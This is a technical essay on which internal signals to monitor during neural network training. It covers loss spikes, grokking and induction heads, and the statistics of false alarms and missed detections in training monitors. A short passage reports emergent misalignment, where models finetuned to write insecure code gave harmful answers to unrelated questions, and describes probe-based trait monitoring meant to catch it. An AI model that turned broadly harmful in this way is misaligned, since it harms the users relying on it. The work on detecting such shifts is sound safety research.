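# Choosing which internal signals to monitor during neural network training

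## What training logs record and which changes they should catch

Training monitoring means recording statistics about a neural network while it learns and watching them for important changes. Some changes are faults, such as a sudden breakdown of learning. Others are new abilities or habits, which can appear within a small part of a run that lasts for weeks. Choosing what to monitor is difficult because software can record thousands of numbers during a run, and most of them carry no information about the change an observer wants to catch.

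A training run repeats the same step many times. In each step, the software draws a batch of examples and the network makes a prediction for each. For a language model, the examples are text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the task is to predict the next token. The loss measures how wrong the predictions were, averaged over the batch. The software uses the loss to compute the gradient, which measures how fast the loss would rise if each of the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) were increased on its own. The optimiser, the rule that updates the weights, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that should lower the loss, and the learning rate sets how far. The software periodically saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. A seed fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights, so if two runs differ only in their seed, any difference in their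 results is due to chance.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Institute of Foundation Models, describes six open language models, the largest of which has about 375 billion weights. That model's main training phase took 450,000 steps of about 34 million tokens each. The team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps and usually kept one every 5,000 steps for evaluation. Recording a signal (any number computed from the model or its training process and tracked over time) at every step of that run gives 450,000 readings, while computing it only from the kept checkpoints gives about 90. If a change starts and finishes between two of those checkpoints, there are readings from before and after the change but none from during it.

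### The kinds of signal

Recording the training loss requires no extra computation, because training already has to compute it. Developers usually also measure the loss on held-out text. This takes some extra forward passes, in which the network makes predictions without any update to its weights.

Norms are the next easiest signals to compute. The norm of a list of numbers is its overall size, the square root of the sum of the squares. A large gradient norm means the loss is steep at the current weights. Many large runs already compute this number because they clip gradients, which means shrinking any gradient whose norm exceeds a limit (1.0 for the K2-Horizon models). Computing the norm of the weights takes one pass over the weights. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on the same institute's previous model, lists loss spikes, gradient norms and weight norms as the three signals its team focused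 on. Many more signals can be tracked with moderate extra computation. *Cockpit* (Schneider, Dangel and Hennig, 2021) presents a debugging tool with twelve such quantities, grouped into three tiers by how much computation they add. The gradient norm and the distance from the starting weights are in the tier that adds the least. Tracking all twelve kept the running time well below double on the paper's benchmark problems.

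Activations are the intermediate numbers that a network produces between input and prediction, and any summary of them can serve as a signal. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, other signals come from attention heads, which copy information to each token from some of the earlier ones. For tokens *i* and *j*, a head computes an attention logit, z_ij = ⟨q_i, k_j⟩ / √d, where q_i and k_j are vectors of length d that the head derives from the two tokens. The softmax function turns the logits into weights that sum to one. When the largest logit grows very large, nearly all the weight falls on one token, and training can become unstable. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) uses the maximum logit to distinguish two kinds of failure. In runs that broke down because of noisy data, the maximum logit never passed 4,000, the threshold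 for breakdowns caused by a high learning rate. These statistics need not be recorded at every step. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) logged attention statistics every 10 updates and the gradient norm of each layer every 50.

Curvature has traditionally taken a lot of computation to measure. The gradient gives the slope of the loss, and curvature is the rate at which that slope changes. The Hessian describes curvature in full, as a table of second derivatives with a row and a column for every weight. Its largest eigenvalue, λ, is the curvature in the sharpest direction, and it limits how large the learning rate can be. If the loss along one direction is λw²/2, a step with learning rate η takes w to (1 − ηλ)w, which is further from the minimum whenever η exceeds 2/λ. The Hessian of a large model is too big to write out, so standard methods estimate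 λ by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by a vector, sometimes hundreds of times. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, note that this has kept most studies to networks of around 10 million weights. They instead search for the smallest learning rate η_c at which the next step would raise the loss, and record 2/η_c as the "critical sharpness". The search takes five or six forward passes, and they have applied it to models of up to 7 billion weights.

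Probe scores measure a specific property of the model's internals. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built one for each of seven traits, including harmlessness, in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They ran the original model on 150 prompts that told it to show the trait and 150 that told it to do the opposite, averaged the activations of each group, and took the difference between the averages as the trait's direction. At every later checkpoint, they averaged the activations on 115 neutral prompts and measured how far that average had moved along the direction. Each checkpoint takes 115 additional forward passes, and the model does not have to generate any text. Other probe scores come from attention patterns, such as how much attention a head gives to the previous token.

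Small behavioural tests measure what the model does, and some take little compute. One example is the in-context learning score, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th. This isolates how much the model gains from the extra context. Tests in which the model writes free answers and a second model grades them take far more compute, so a developer can use fewer of them in each training run.

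### Four changes worth catching

A transition is a marked change in what a model does, or in how it works, over a short part of training. Most of the monitoring research relevant to this report covers four examples.

A loss spike is a sharp, temporary jump in the training loss. Many are harmless and last a few steps, but others ruin a stretch of training. During one spike in the largest K2-Horizon run, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The run then resumed from a checkpoint about 2,100 steps before the spike.

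In grokking, a model gets its training examples right early on but starts to get unseen examples right only much later. The usual demonstration is modular arithmetic. ICLR Blogposts' *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* trains a one-layer transformer on 80% of the sums (x + y) mod 113 and tests it on the rest. A common explanation is that two subnetworks compete, one that stores answers and one that does the arithmetic, and the second takes over late in training. Grokking occurs almost only in closed tasks like this, and Barez and colleagues caution that no one has shown that quantitative findings about grokking carry over to training large language models.

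An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. After the sequence A B C A B, it attends to the token that followed the earlier B and raises the probability of C. It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which marks each position with the token that came before it. The induction head can then find the position marked "B" and copy the token there. Barez and colleagues report that induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training in the models that Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022. The in-context learning score changed abruptly in the same window.

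Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows finetuning on a narrow task. Finetuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) finetuned models to write insecure code and found harmful behaviour unrelated to code. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the paper (2026), the finetuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original gave none. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts in a preregistered survey failed to predict the result.

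### How an average hides a change

Only the first of these four changes is by definition a change in the loss. The other three may barely affect it. For example, if a new skill lowers the loss by 2 on one token in 200, the average loss falls by only 0.01. At one point in the largest K2-Horizon run, the loss ordinarily fluctuated by about 0.012, so even a sudden drop of 0.01 would be hidden by the noise.

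In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) trained a small transformer to add three-digit numbers. Some output digits require a carry from the column to the right, which is a separate skill from adding two digits. They tracked the loss on each of 5,000 output tokens and grouped tokens whose loss curves had similar shapes. The groups matched the digit positions but didn't isolate carrying, since carries made up at most 51% of any group. They then split each token's loss into the parts due to movement of the weights in different directions, and grouped the tokens again for each direction. Carries now made up as much as 97% of a group. More than a third of the new groups also showed a sharp change after step 1,000, when the average loss was already flat. The average can miss such changes because many S-shaped drops at different times add up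 to a smooth curve. The method requires Hessian calculations and frequent checkpoints, which has so far limited it to small models.

A visible change in the loss can also be misleading. ICLR Blogposts points out that a bump may mean that the model met a batch of gibberish or that it was acquiring in-context learning, and it is impossible to tell which from the curve alone. Two runs can also have nearly the same loss curve for opposite reasons. In an example from Schneider and colleagues, one run needs a lower learning rate because its steps are so large that it bounces between the walls of a valley, while the other needs a higher learning rate because its steps are too small and it makes slow progress.

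### Three reasons to choose a signal

A theory-derived measure is a signal chosen because a general mathematical theory predicts that it should change. Curvature is the standard example. The calculation above supplies the signal and a threshold, 2/η, before the run has produced any data. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) reports that in a language model with 187 million weights, the curvature along the gradient, adjusted for the optimiser, passed that threshold as a loss spike began.

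A mechanism-derived measure tracks a known part of the circuit or behaviour being monitored. For induction, one such measure is the strength of the previous-token head, since the induction head cannot work without it. Whether a measure is mechanism-derived depends on why it was chosen, and authors do not always label their measures this way. The seven trait directions in Nghiem and colleagues' work are mechanism-derived because the team chose them for their connection with the misbehaviour it wanted to detect. The team calls them "theory-driven", but no general theory of learning predicts that these directions should move.

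Generic statistics, such as the gradient norm, are signals that people record because they take little compute and are customary to log. An exploratory dashboard is a large collection of these statistics that people inspect without fixing predictions in advance.

Each reason has a weakness. A theory of curvature applies to any network but doesn't predict which skill the network is about to learn. A measure derived from a mechanism requires someone to have already understood the mechanism, so it is of little use for catching unforeseen changes. Generic statistics don't require that understanding, but without it an unusual reading is hard to interpret. Experiments would have to show which of the three works best, and the answer may differ between kinds of transition.

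### Forecasting, detecting and finding afterwards

In claims about timing, an event is a transition defined by a stated criterion, such as accuracy first passing 99%. An alarm is the moment a signal meets a stated rule meant to indicate the event, and the lead time is the number of steps from the alarm to the event. The event criterion has to be usable during the run. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, first defined an event as the point where a score reached half of its maximum over the run, but dropped this definition after a late outlier spoiled it. The definition also couldn't be applied during a run, because the maximum isn't known until the run ends.

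Forecasting means giving a time for the event before it happens, with enough lead to be useful. Detection means raising the alarm as the event occurs. Howe calls a detection rule a "nowcast" and warns that it can look impressive, because a rule that fires just as each run changes will rank the runs perfectly from earliest to latest and still give no warning. Retrospective finding uses the finished run. In an example from ICLR Blogposts, a statistical model fitted to weight statistics from a whole grokking run divided the run into three phases that roughly match memorisation, generalisation and convergence. The phases are informative about how the network learned, but the model used late checkpoints, which a person watching the run live would not have had, to help label the early ones.

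Most of the evidence for early warning is retrospective. Researchers typically study the mechanism in the finished model, derive a measure from it, and then apply that measure to old checkpoints. Barez and colleagues conclude that such signals need to be tested on new runs before anyone relies on them.

By the time a behavioural test detects a dangerous ability, the model already has it, and so do any copies saved since it formed. A warning before the ability forms would let the developer pause training, change the data or tighten security around the weights. It could also save computing time. The deepest rollback in the main training of the largest K2-Horizon model discarded 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens. Developers can also use internal signals that take little compute to decide when to run the more demanding behavioural tests, which is useful even if the signals give no advance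 warning. Barez and colleagues outline a full loop in which the developer sets an acceptable range for a quantity, monitors it, intervenes when it leaves that range and then tests the model again. They know of no published system that does all of this at scale. *K2-Horizon* describes an automatic monitor that does part of it for the training loss alone, rewinding the run to a checkpoint when the loss stays too high. Every such intervention wastes time if the alarm was false, and logging more signals creates more chances for a false alarm.

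## How many signals and repeated checks produce false alarms and misses

If a monitor raises an alarm whenever a signal is higher than 95% of its normal readings, even a signal unrelated to the event will set off the alarm at 5% of checkpoints. For *m* such signals that vary independently, each with false alarm rate *a*, the chance that all of them stay below their thresholds at a given checkpoint is (1 − a)^m. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore 1 − (1 − a)^m, which statisticians call the family-wise error rate. With 53 signals and a = 5%, it is 93%.

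The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of signals. To keep the family-wise rate at 5% with 53 signals, each signal may fire falsely at only 0.05/53, or about 0.09%, of checkpoints. If the noise is Gaussian, this raises each threshold from 1.64 to 3.11 standard deviations above the mean. The correction holds whether or not the signals are independent, because the chance that at least one fires falsely is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

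Controlling the false discovery rate is a less strict approach that limits the expected share of false findings among the flagged signals. The usual procedure, which Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, starts from each signal's p-value, the chance of a reading at least this extreme if nothing had changed. The analyst sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank *k* at which the p-value is no more than kq/m, where *q* is the acceptable share, and flags the first *k* signals. With 100 signals and q = 10%, ten signals with p-values below 0.01 all pass, whereas Bonferroni at the same 10% would require each p-value to be below 0.001. The procedure works well for a retrospective study that screens many signals for a few to follow up, where one false finding in ten does little harm. It is less suited to a live monitor, where a single false alarm may stop the run.

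Real signals are rarely independent; the gradient norms of neighbouring layers, for example, tend to rise and fall together. Correlation doesn't change the expected number of false alarms, m × a per checkpoint, but it concentrates them in fewer checkpoints. If all 53 signals were copies of one signal with a 5% false-alarm rate, the family-wise rate would also be 5%, and Bonferroni would set each signal's allowed false-alarm rate 53 times lower than necessary. The most direct way to find the real family-wise rate is to count how often at least one signal fires in runs without the event.

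### The cost of alarms on useless signals

A run as long as K2-Horizon's main training phase would have 450 checkpoints if it saved one every 1,000 steps. If the monitor reads 100 signals at each checkpoint, it takes 45,000 readings. If the team will tolerate two false alarms over the whole run, each reading can have a false-alarm probability of 2/45,000. Under Gaussian noise, each threshold must be about 3.92 standard deviations above the mean. With only 5 signals, there are 2,250 readings, and the threshold drops to about 3.12 standard deviations.

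Suppose that exactly one signal is informative, and that it rises by 3.5 standard deviations when the event is near. Its reading passes the threshold of 3.12 if the noise is above −0.38, which happens 65% of the time. It passes the threshold of 3.92 if the noise is above 0.42, which happens 34% of the time. The 95 extra signals therefore roughly halve the chance of catching the event at a single check. The table also gives figures for a stricter target, a 5% chance of any false alarm during the run.

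| Signals with an alarm | False alarms allowed per run | Threshold (standard deviations) | Chance of catching the shift at one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | two on average | 3.12 | 65% |
| 100 | two on average | 3.92 | 34% |
| 5 | 5% chance of any | 4.08 | 28% |
| 100 | 5% chance of any | 4.73 | 11% |

Monitoring twenty times as many signals raises the threshold by only 0.8 standard deviations, which hardly affects the detection of large shifts. A shift of 6 would still pass the 3.92 threshold 98% of the time. The larger set can even detect problems more often if it contains more information. If three of the 100 signals shifted by 3.5, with independent noise, at least one of them would pass the threshold 71% of the time, compared with 65% for one good signal among five. But a team would need some evidence that the other two useful signals exist before accepting a higher threshold to include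 them.

Putting an alarm on a useless signal makes the monitor less sensitive to everything else. Recording the signal without an alarm doesn't have this effect and takes only a little computation and storage, so a team can log all 100 signals, attach alarms to five, and keep the other 95 for working out afterwards what happened.

### Checks repeated over time

The example treats the readings as independent, but most training signals are autocorrelated, meaning that a high reading tends to follow another high reading. If neighbouring readings have correlation φ, and the correlation fades geometrically with distance, *n* readings estimate the average only as precisely as n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ) independent ones would. At φ = 0.9, 450 readings are as precise as about 24 independent ones. Smoothing a curve raises φ further.

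A common test for a rising trend uses Kendall's τ, a rank correlation between a signal and time that runs from −1 for a steady fall to 1 for a steady rise. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, point out that the standard significance test for τ assumes independent points. But researchers usually compute their signals over a sliding window, so neighbouring points share most of their data. With enough points, the test will find a significant trend even when there is nothing to warn of. In one of Boettiger and Hastings's simulations of a stable population, a warning signal rose with a τ of 0.7 by chance.

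A related mistake is to count readings as cases, which is called pseudoreplication. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives the example of a researcher who simulates a million network packets in one run and reports a sample size of a million, when the researcher has one experimental unit observed a million times. Similarly, if the question is whether a signal rises before an event, one training run is one case, however many checkpoints it has. Krishnamachari suggests 10 seeds as a practical minimum and 30 as a comfortable number.

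Sequential detection is the branch of statistics that deals with repeated checks directly. It describes a rule by its mean time to a false alarm, in place of an error rate per check, and by its detection delay, the average number of checks between a real change and the alarm. The best-known rule is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Let x_t be the reading at check *t*, measured in standard deviations from its normal level. The monitor updates

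S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

and raises the alarm when S_t exceeds a limit *h*. The allowance *k* is usually half the shift worth catching. While readings are normal, subtracting *k* keeps pulling the sum back towards zero. After a lasting shift the sum climbs, even if no single reading looks unusual.

CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 raises a false alarm about once every 930 checks on average, and it detects a shift of one standard deviation after about 10 checks. A plain threshold set at 3.07 standard deviations has the same false alarm rate but takes about 52 checks to detect that shift. The plain threshold is slightly faster for large, sudden shifts. It detects a shift of 3.5 standard deviations after 1.5 checks on average, while CUSUM takes a little over two. CUSUM therefore suits slow drifts better, and a plain threshold is good enough for sudden changes such as a loss spike.

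With CUSUM, adding useless signals delays detection. To average two false alarms in 450 checks across all signals, the mean time to a false alarm on each signal must be 1,125 checks with 5 signals and 22,500 with 100. By a standard approximation, going from 5 signals to 100 raises the threshold *h* from about 5.2 to 8.2, and the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from about 11 checks to 17. At one check per 1,000 steps, the alarm comes about 6,000 steps later.

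These figures assume independent readings and a fixed normal level. Positive autocorrelation brings false alarms much sooner, and some signals, such as the norm of the weights, may drift throughout training even when nothing is wrong. A team can therefore start with limits from a textbook table but has to check them against ordinary runs.

### Base rates and the cost of each error

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common the event is. If an alarm fires in 90% of runs with the event and 5% of runs without it, 95% of its alarms are correct when half of all runs have the event, but only 15% are correct when one run in 100 has it. The same alarm can therefore do well in a study where half the runs have the event and still be wrong most of the times it fires in practice, if the event is rare there. The same arithmetic applies to checkpoints. If the shift in the worked example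 lasts for a single check, the monitor with 5 signals raises an average of 0.65 true alarms and two false ones per run, so about a quarter of its alarms are correct. With 100 signals, 14% are correct.

Researchers often summarise a signal by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of events caught against the false alarm rate as the threshold varies. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen case with the event scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing studies, but most of a signal's alarms can still be false even when its AUROC is good.

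The area under the ROC curve also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Boettiger and Hastings compared two warning signals for population collapse on simulated data, a rise in variance and the likelihood under an explicit model of a system approaching a tipping point. At a false alarm rate of 5%, they detected 25% of collapses using variance and 61% using the model. When they set the thresholds to detect 90% of collapses, the false alarm rate on stable series was 49% for variance and 55% for the model, so the better method depended on the threshold.

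A signal with good theoretical support can still fail this kind of comparison, as a recent test on beehives shows. According to the theory of critical slowing down, a system near certain tipping points recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its variance and autocorrelation should rise. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, using temperature records from ten hives, five of which collapsed after a mite infestation. Both signals often rose before a collapse, but they also rose in hives that survived. The plain average temperature did better than both. On daily averages, its AUROC was 0.57, compared with 0.32 for variance and 0.48 for autocorrelation. On readings taken every 20 minutes, its AUROC was 0.66, compared with 0.53 for variance and 0.38 for autocorrelation.

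Ten hives are too few to rank the signals. With five hives in each group, the AUROC of a useless signal has a standard deviation of about 0.19, so even 0.66 is compatible with guessing. Simulations by Proverbio and colleagues help explain the weak results. In a standard model of a bee colony, the theory-derived signals rose before a collapse, as predicted, but the trend became statistically significant only after about 1,600 days of data, and a one-year record gave no lasting warning.

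Choosing a threshold also requires a view on what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability that the event is coming, given the reading. Let C_F be the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss. Raising the alarm is worthwhile when p × C_M is greater than (1 − p) × C_F, which means when

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

Suppose a false alarm loses 250 steps, the gap between checkpoints in the largest K2-Horizon run, and a miss loses 4,217, the length of that run's deepest rollback. The alarm should then fire once *p*, the probability of a real shift, passes 5.6%. For one informative signal that shifts by 3.5 standard deviations at one of 450 checks, Bayes' rule gives a threshold of about 2.7 standard deviations. The monitor detects the shift 79% of the time and raises 1.6 false alarms per run. If both errors lost the same number of steps, the threshold would be about 3.5 standard deviations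 and the monitor would detect only half of the shifts.

The conventional 5% significance level is set without regard to any of this. Boettiger and Hastings object that hypothesis testing treats false positives as the worse error. In a warning system, that means preferring an unpredicted catastrophe to a false alarm. Under the cost rule, each response also has its own threshold. An extra behavioural test costs little, so a fairly weak reading can justify it, whereas stopping the run requires a much higher *p*.

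### Studying only the systems that collapsed

Many tests of warning signals look backwards from known events. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) show in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* that this inflates a signal's apparent success. A prosecutor commits the fallacy by showing that an innocent person would be very unlikely to match the evidence, then concluding that the matching defendant is very unlikely to be innocent. The conclusion doesn't follow, because in a city of millions several innocent people may match.

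The study simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a critical size. All the parameters stayed constant, so the population was never approaching a tipping point, but some runs eventually collapsed by chance. The study took 266 of these runs, cut each one off just before the collapse, and measured the trend in variance and autocorrelation. Rising trends were more common in these runs than in the simulations as a whole. To reach the critical size by chance, a population has to fall quickly and without recovering, and such a fall raises both signals when it fills a large part of the measuring window. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), a follow-up, adds that any unusually large excursion can have this effect, even if the population then recovers.

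Boettiger and Hastings argue that at the moment of the forecast the population was still more likely to recover than to collapse, so the later collapse of these runs does not make the warnings correct. They recommend repeating the experiment and keeping every run, whatever its outcome.

A more recent study has the same problem. Saqr, López-Pernas and colleagues (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out*, applied six signals from the same theory to 9,401 pupils using a mathematics platform and found warnings for 88.2% of them. All of these pupils had dropped out, so the study can't show whether the same rule would flag as many pupils who carried on. In 14.5% of cases, the warnings appeared only in the first half of a pupil's record. Saqr and colleagues considered whether these were false alarms, but found that many came before a large change in the pupil's scores, upwards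 in 59% of cases and downwards in 41%, and concluded that they had often marked a different transition. Very few alarms can be false if a rise in scores, a fall in scores and dropping out all count as events.

Testing a signal only on runs where the event happens can hide its false alarms. In *Feature Lottery?*, Yang (2026) attaches a small clustering model to a network's activations and tracks the ratio β/β_c, where β measures how tightly the clusters are drawn and β_c is one divided by the variance of the activations in their most spread-out direction. Theory predicts that separate clusters can start to form once the ratio passes 1. In experiments on grokking, this happened within the first 60 steps in all 12 runs that went on to generalise. The ratio passed 1 just as early in three runs without weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights during training), which had not generalised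 after 50,000 steps. As an alarm for grokking, the crossing therefore caught all 12 events but also gave a false alarm in all three of the other runs.

Yang interprets the crossing as the point where the network becomes able to generalise, with weight decay determining how long it then takes to do so. That may well be correct, but in that case the forecast comes from the weight decay setting, which the experimenter knew before the run. The average time to generalisation also ranged from 1,250 to 38,150 steps across configurations, while the crossing point hardly changed.

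In some systems, these errors are inherent. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show warning signals despite having no critical transition. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, find that a population in simple ecological models can collapse without triggering the usual signals. Whether a signal responds depends on the direction in which the system becomes unstable, and researchers often learn that direction only after the collapse.

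### Forking paths

Corrections such as Bonferroni's require knowing how many tests there were. *The Garden of Forking Paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) argues that this number can be large even when the analyst ran only one test, if the analyst would have made different choices had the data looked different.

Someone who looks at training curves before defining an alarm can choose among many analyses. Ten signals, twelve layers, three smoothing windows, four thresholds and three definitions of the event allow 4,320 combinations. If the alarm is as likely to come before the event as after it in each run, it will come first in all of three runs one time in eight, so about 540 combinations would show a perfect record by chance. The analyst needs to find only one of them, and may sincerely believe it was the obvious one to try.

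In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much such choices affect claims about circuits, the parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour. The model was GPT-2 small, an early language model, and the behaviour was completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale varied seven choices, including the search method, the metric and the size threshold, using only options that published software already offered. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about where the behaviour is located in the network and how many components it involves. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a claim, and 73.2% of pairs of claims disagreed. The most common claim (41.1%) placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) placed it in the late layers.

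The choice of metric mattered most, but even with the metric fixed, 59.4% of pairs still disagreed. Fixing the random seed made almost no difference, so an analyst who repeated a single analysis with five seeds would see stable results and could easily mistake them for reliable ones. Part of the disagreement reflects circuit size, and it falls to 27% among circuits of equal size. Mahale tested only one model and one task, but the result matters for mechanism-derived measures because analysts who disagree about which components form the circuit will monitor different parts of the network.

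The choice of how to define an event can also change the result. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, followed 91 simple tasks through the training of language models from four families and ranked the tasks by when each model learned them. When "learned" meant reaching 80% accuracy, the rankings agreed well, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs of models and a minimum of 0.64. When it meant reaching a set fraction of the model's own best score, the agreement dropped substantially. Liu and colleagues suggest that a weak model can reach most of its own best score early without being able to do the task. They report results for both definitions, so readers can see that the finding holds for only one. Howe's discarded half-of-maximum definition was also relative.

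A metric can make gradual improvement look like a sudden event. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), about abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability *r*, independently, it passes with probability r^10. As *r* rises from 0.80 to 0.90 to 0.97, the pass rate rises from 11% to 35% to 74%. A score that gives partial credit shows no such jump. The same calculation applies to a single model during training. An internal signal that changes smoothly could then look like an early warning of the jump, although both reflect the same gradual learning. All-or-nothing scores are still useful, since a nearly correct program may be worthless, but when the jump appears depends on the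 scoring rule as well as the model.

Alarm thresholds raise the same problem. In a second set of experiments, Yang trained an image model under DINO, a method that learns without labels, and disrupted the training in several ways. In one disrupted run, the β/β_c ratio had diverged from the healthy run's by epoch 2 (an epoch is one pass through the data), while the model's accuracy at grouping images diverged only by epoch 10. This eight-epoch lead depends on two thresholds, 0.5 units on a logarithmic scale for the ratio and 5% for accuracy, which Yang describes as heuristic and chosen after the fact. Yang also ran only one seed per condition, so we can't tell how far two healthy runs would drift apart by chance, and the false alarm rate of the 0.5 threshold is unknown. Another disrupted run crossed the threshold equally early but ended up more accurate than the healthy one, at about 70% against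 55%.

### The case against correction

Not all statisticians accept that many comparisons call for stricter thresholds. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, recommend a multilevel model, which estimates all the effects together and moves each estimate towards the others. In the simplest version, the true effects vary around a mean μ with variance τ², and each measurement y adds noise with variance σ². The adjusted estimate is

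μ + (y − μ) × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

If σ = 1 and τ = 0.5, a signal measured at 3.5 above the mean shrinks to 0.7 above it. The most extreme of 100 signals shrinks by the largest amount, which removes much of the apparent difference that made it stand out. A Bonferroni correction leaves the estimate at 3.5 and only widens the uncertainty around it.

This method is often better for comparing signals across many runs, because it also estimates how well each signal works. Its weakness is that it assumes the effects come from one common distribution. If 99 signals are useless and one is excellent, assuming a bell-shaped distribution shrinks the estimate for the excellent one too. The method also protects against false alarms only for the effects that the model pools. *Generics in science communication* (2026), a study of how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret general statements about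 research, did not correct for multiple comparisons, on the grounds that its models pooled across participants and across the conclusions they read. If such a model estimates a comparison separately, as a fixed effect, the estimate is not shrunk and does not get this protection.

Rubin (2020) objects on different grounds in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?*, arguing that the number of tests matters only when a claim rests on all of them jointly. A researcher who tests 20 colours of jelly bean and claims that "jelly beans of any color" are linked to acne needs to correct for 20 tests. On this view, an error rate belongs to the test behind a specific claim, and tests the researcher might have run if the data had been different are irrelevant to it. Rubin holds that a dated plan adds nothing if readers have a clear rationale, open data and a demonstration that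 the result survives other reasonable analyses.

Under this principle, if a team has a reason to believe that previous-token heads must form before induction heads, and tests whether the strength of the previous-token heads predicts induction, the 99 other signals in its logs don't weaken that result. But a monitor that stops the run when any of 100 signals crosses its threshold relies on the joint claim, so by Rubin's rule it needs the correction. So does a paper that reports the best of 100 signals, even if it mentions only that one. Rubin's alternative also depends on someone running the other analyses. Mahale's figures suggest that a claim about a circuit can require thousands of them, and that the claim may not hold.

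In *Inferactive data analysis*, Bi, Markovic and colleagues (2017) propose letting analysts explore the data first, provided that the final test accounts for what they saw. Suppose that an analyst examines a signal only because its reading was above 2 standard deviations. Under Gaussian noise, a useless signal exceeds 3 standard deviations 0.13% of the time, but 5.9% of the time among readings already above 2, so the valid p-value for a reading of 3 is 5.9%. To compute it, the analyst has to describe every look at the data precisely enough to model it, and each look leaves less information for the final test. Bi and colleagues therefore expect an expert who explores little to have a more powerful test than a beginner who tries everything.

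Researchers who train small networks can often avoid the problem by choosing a signal on one set of runs and testing it on new seeds. Few developers would repeat a run of 450,000 steps just to check an alarm, so the evidence for the largest models has to come from smaller ones, and the signal may behave differently at scale.

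## Loss spikes: the gradient norm, theory-derived measures and simple statistics of the loss

One large run can have dozens of loss spikes, so researchers can study them at full scale, which is rarely possible for other transitions. *K2-Horizon* (November 2026) counts the spikes in six pretraining runs and tests whether the gradient norm gave any warning of those in the largest model.

### Counting spikes in a large run

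The level of the loss and the size of its fluctuations both change during a run, so a fixed cut-off makes a poor definition of a spike. The K2-Horizon team instead scored each step by how far its loss lay above recent values:

z_t = (y_t − m_t) / (1.4826 × MAD_t)

y_t is the loss at step *t*, and m_t is the median loss over a trailing window covering 1% of the run. MAD_t, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between the losses in that window and the rolling median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the noise is Gaussian. Medians work well because a few extreme losses barely change them. The same losses would inflate a standard deviation and make the next spike look smaller.

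A spike episode starts when z_t exceeds 5 and ends once z_t stays below 2 for three steps in a row. Gaussian noise would produce a z_t above 5 about once in 3.5 million steps, so it can't explain the dozens of episodes in a run of 450,000 steps. The team took the score from its earlier K2-V2 project rather than designing it around the new data.

When a run resumes from an earlier checkpoint, the steps it had already taken past that checkpoint drop out of the final model's history. The team calls these discarded steps erased branches and the remaining steps the accepted trajectory, and it counted spikes on both. In the table, a rollback is a resumption that goes back more than 250 steps, the usual gap between checkpoints.

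| Model | Steps | Episodes on the accepted trajectory | Episodes on erased branches | Share of episodes in the first 40% of the run | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 91% | 3 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 46% | 1 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43% | 43 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 52% | 13 |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 67% | 5 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 49% | 29 |
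| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 62% | 11 |

In phase 1 of the 375B model, 69% of the episodes were on erased branches, so the finished model's history omits them and makes the run look far more stable than it was. However, the count of 184 overstates the number of separate instabilities, because it counts a spike again each time the run replays the same steps and the spike recurs.

Half of the episodes on the accepted trajectory in phase 1 lasted four steps or fewer, but the median peak z-score was about 17 and the highest was about 950.

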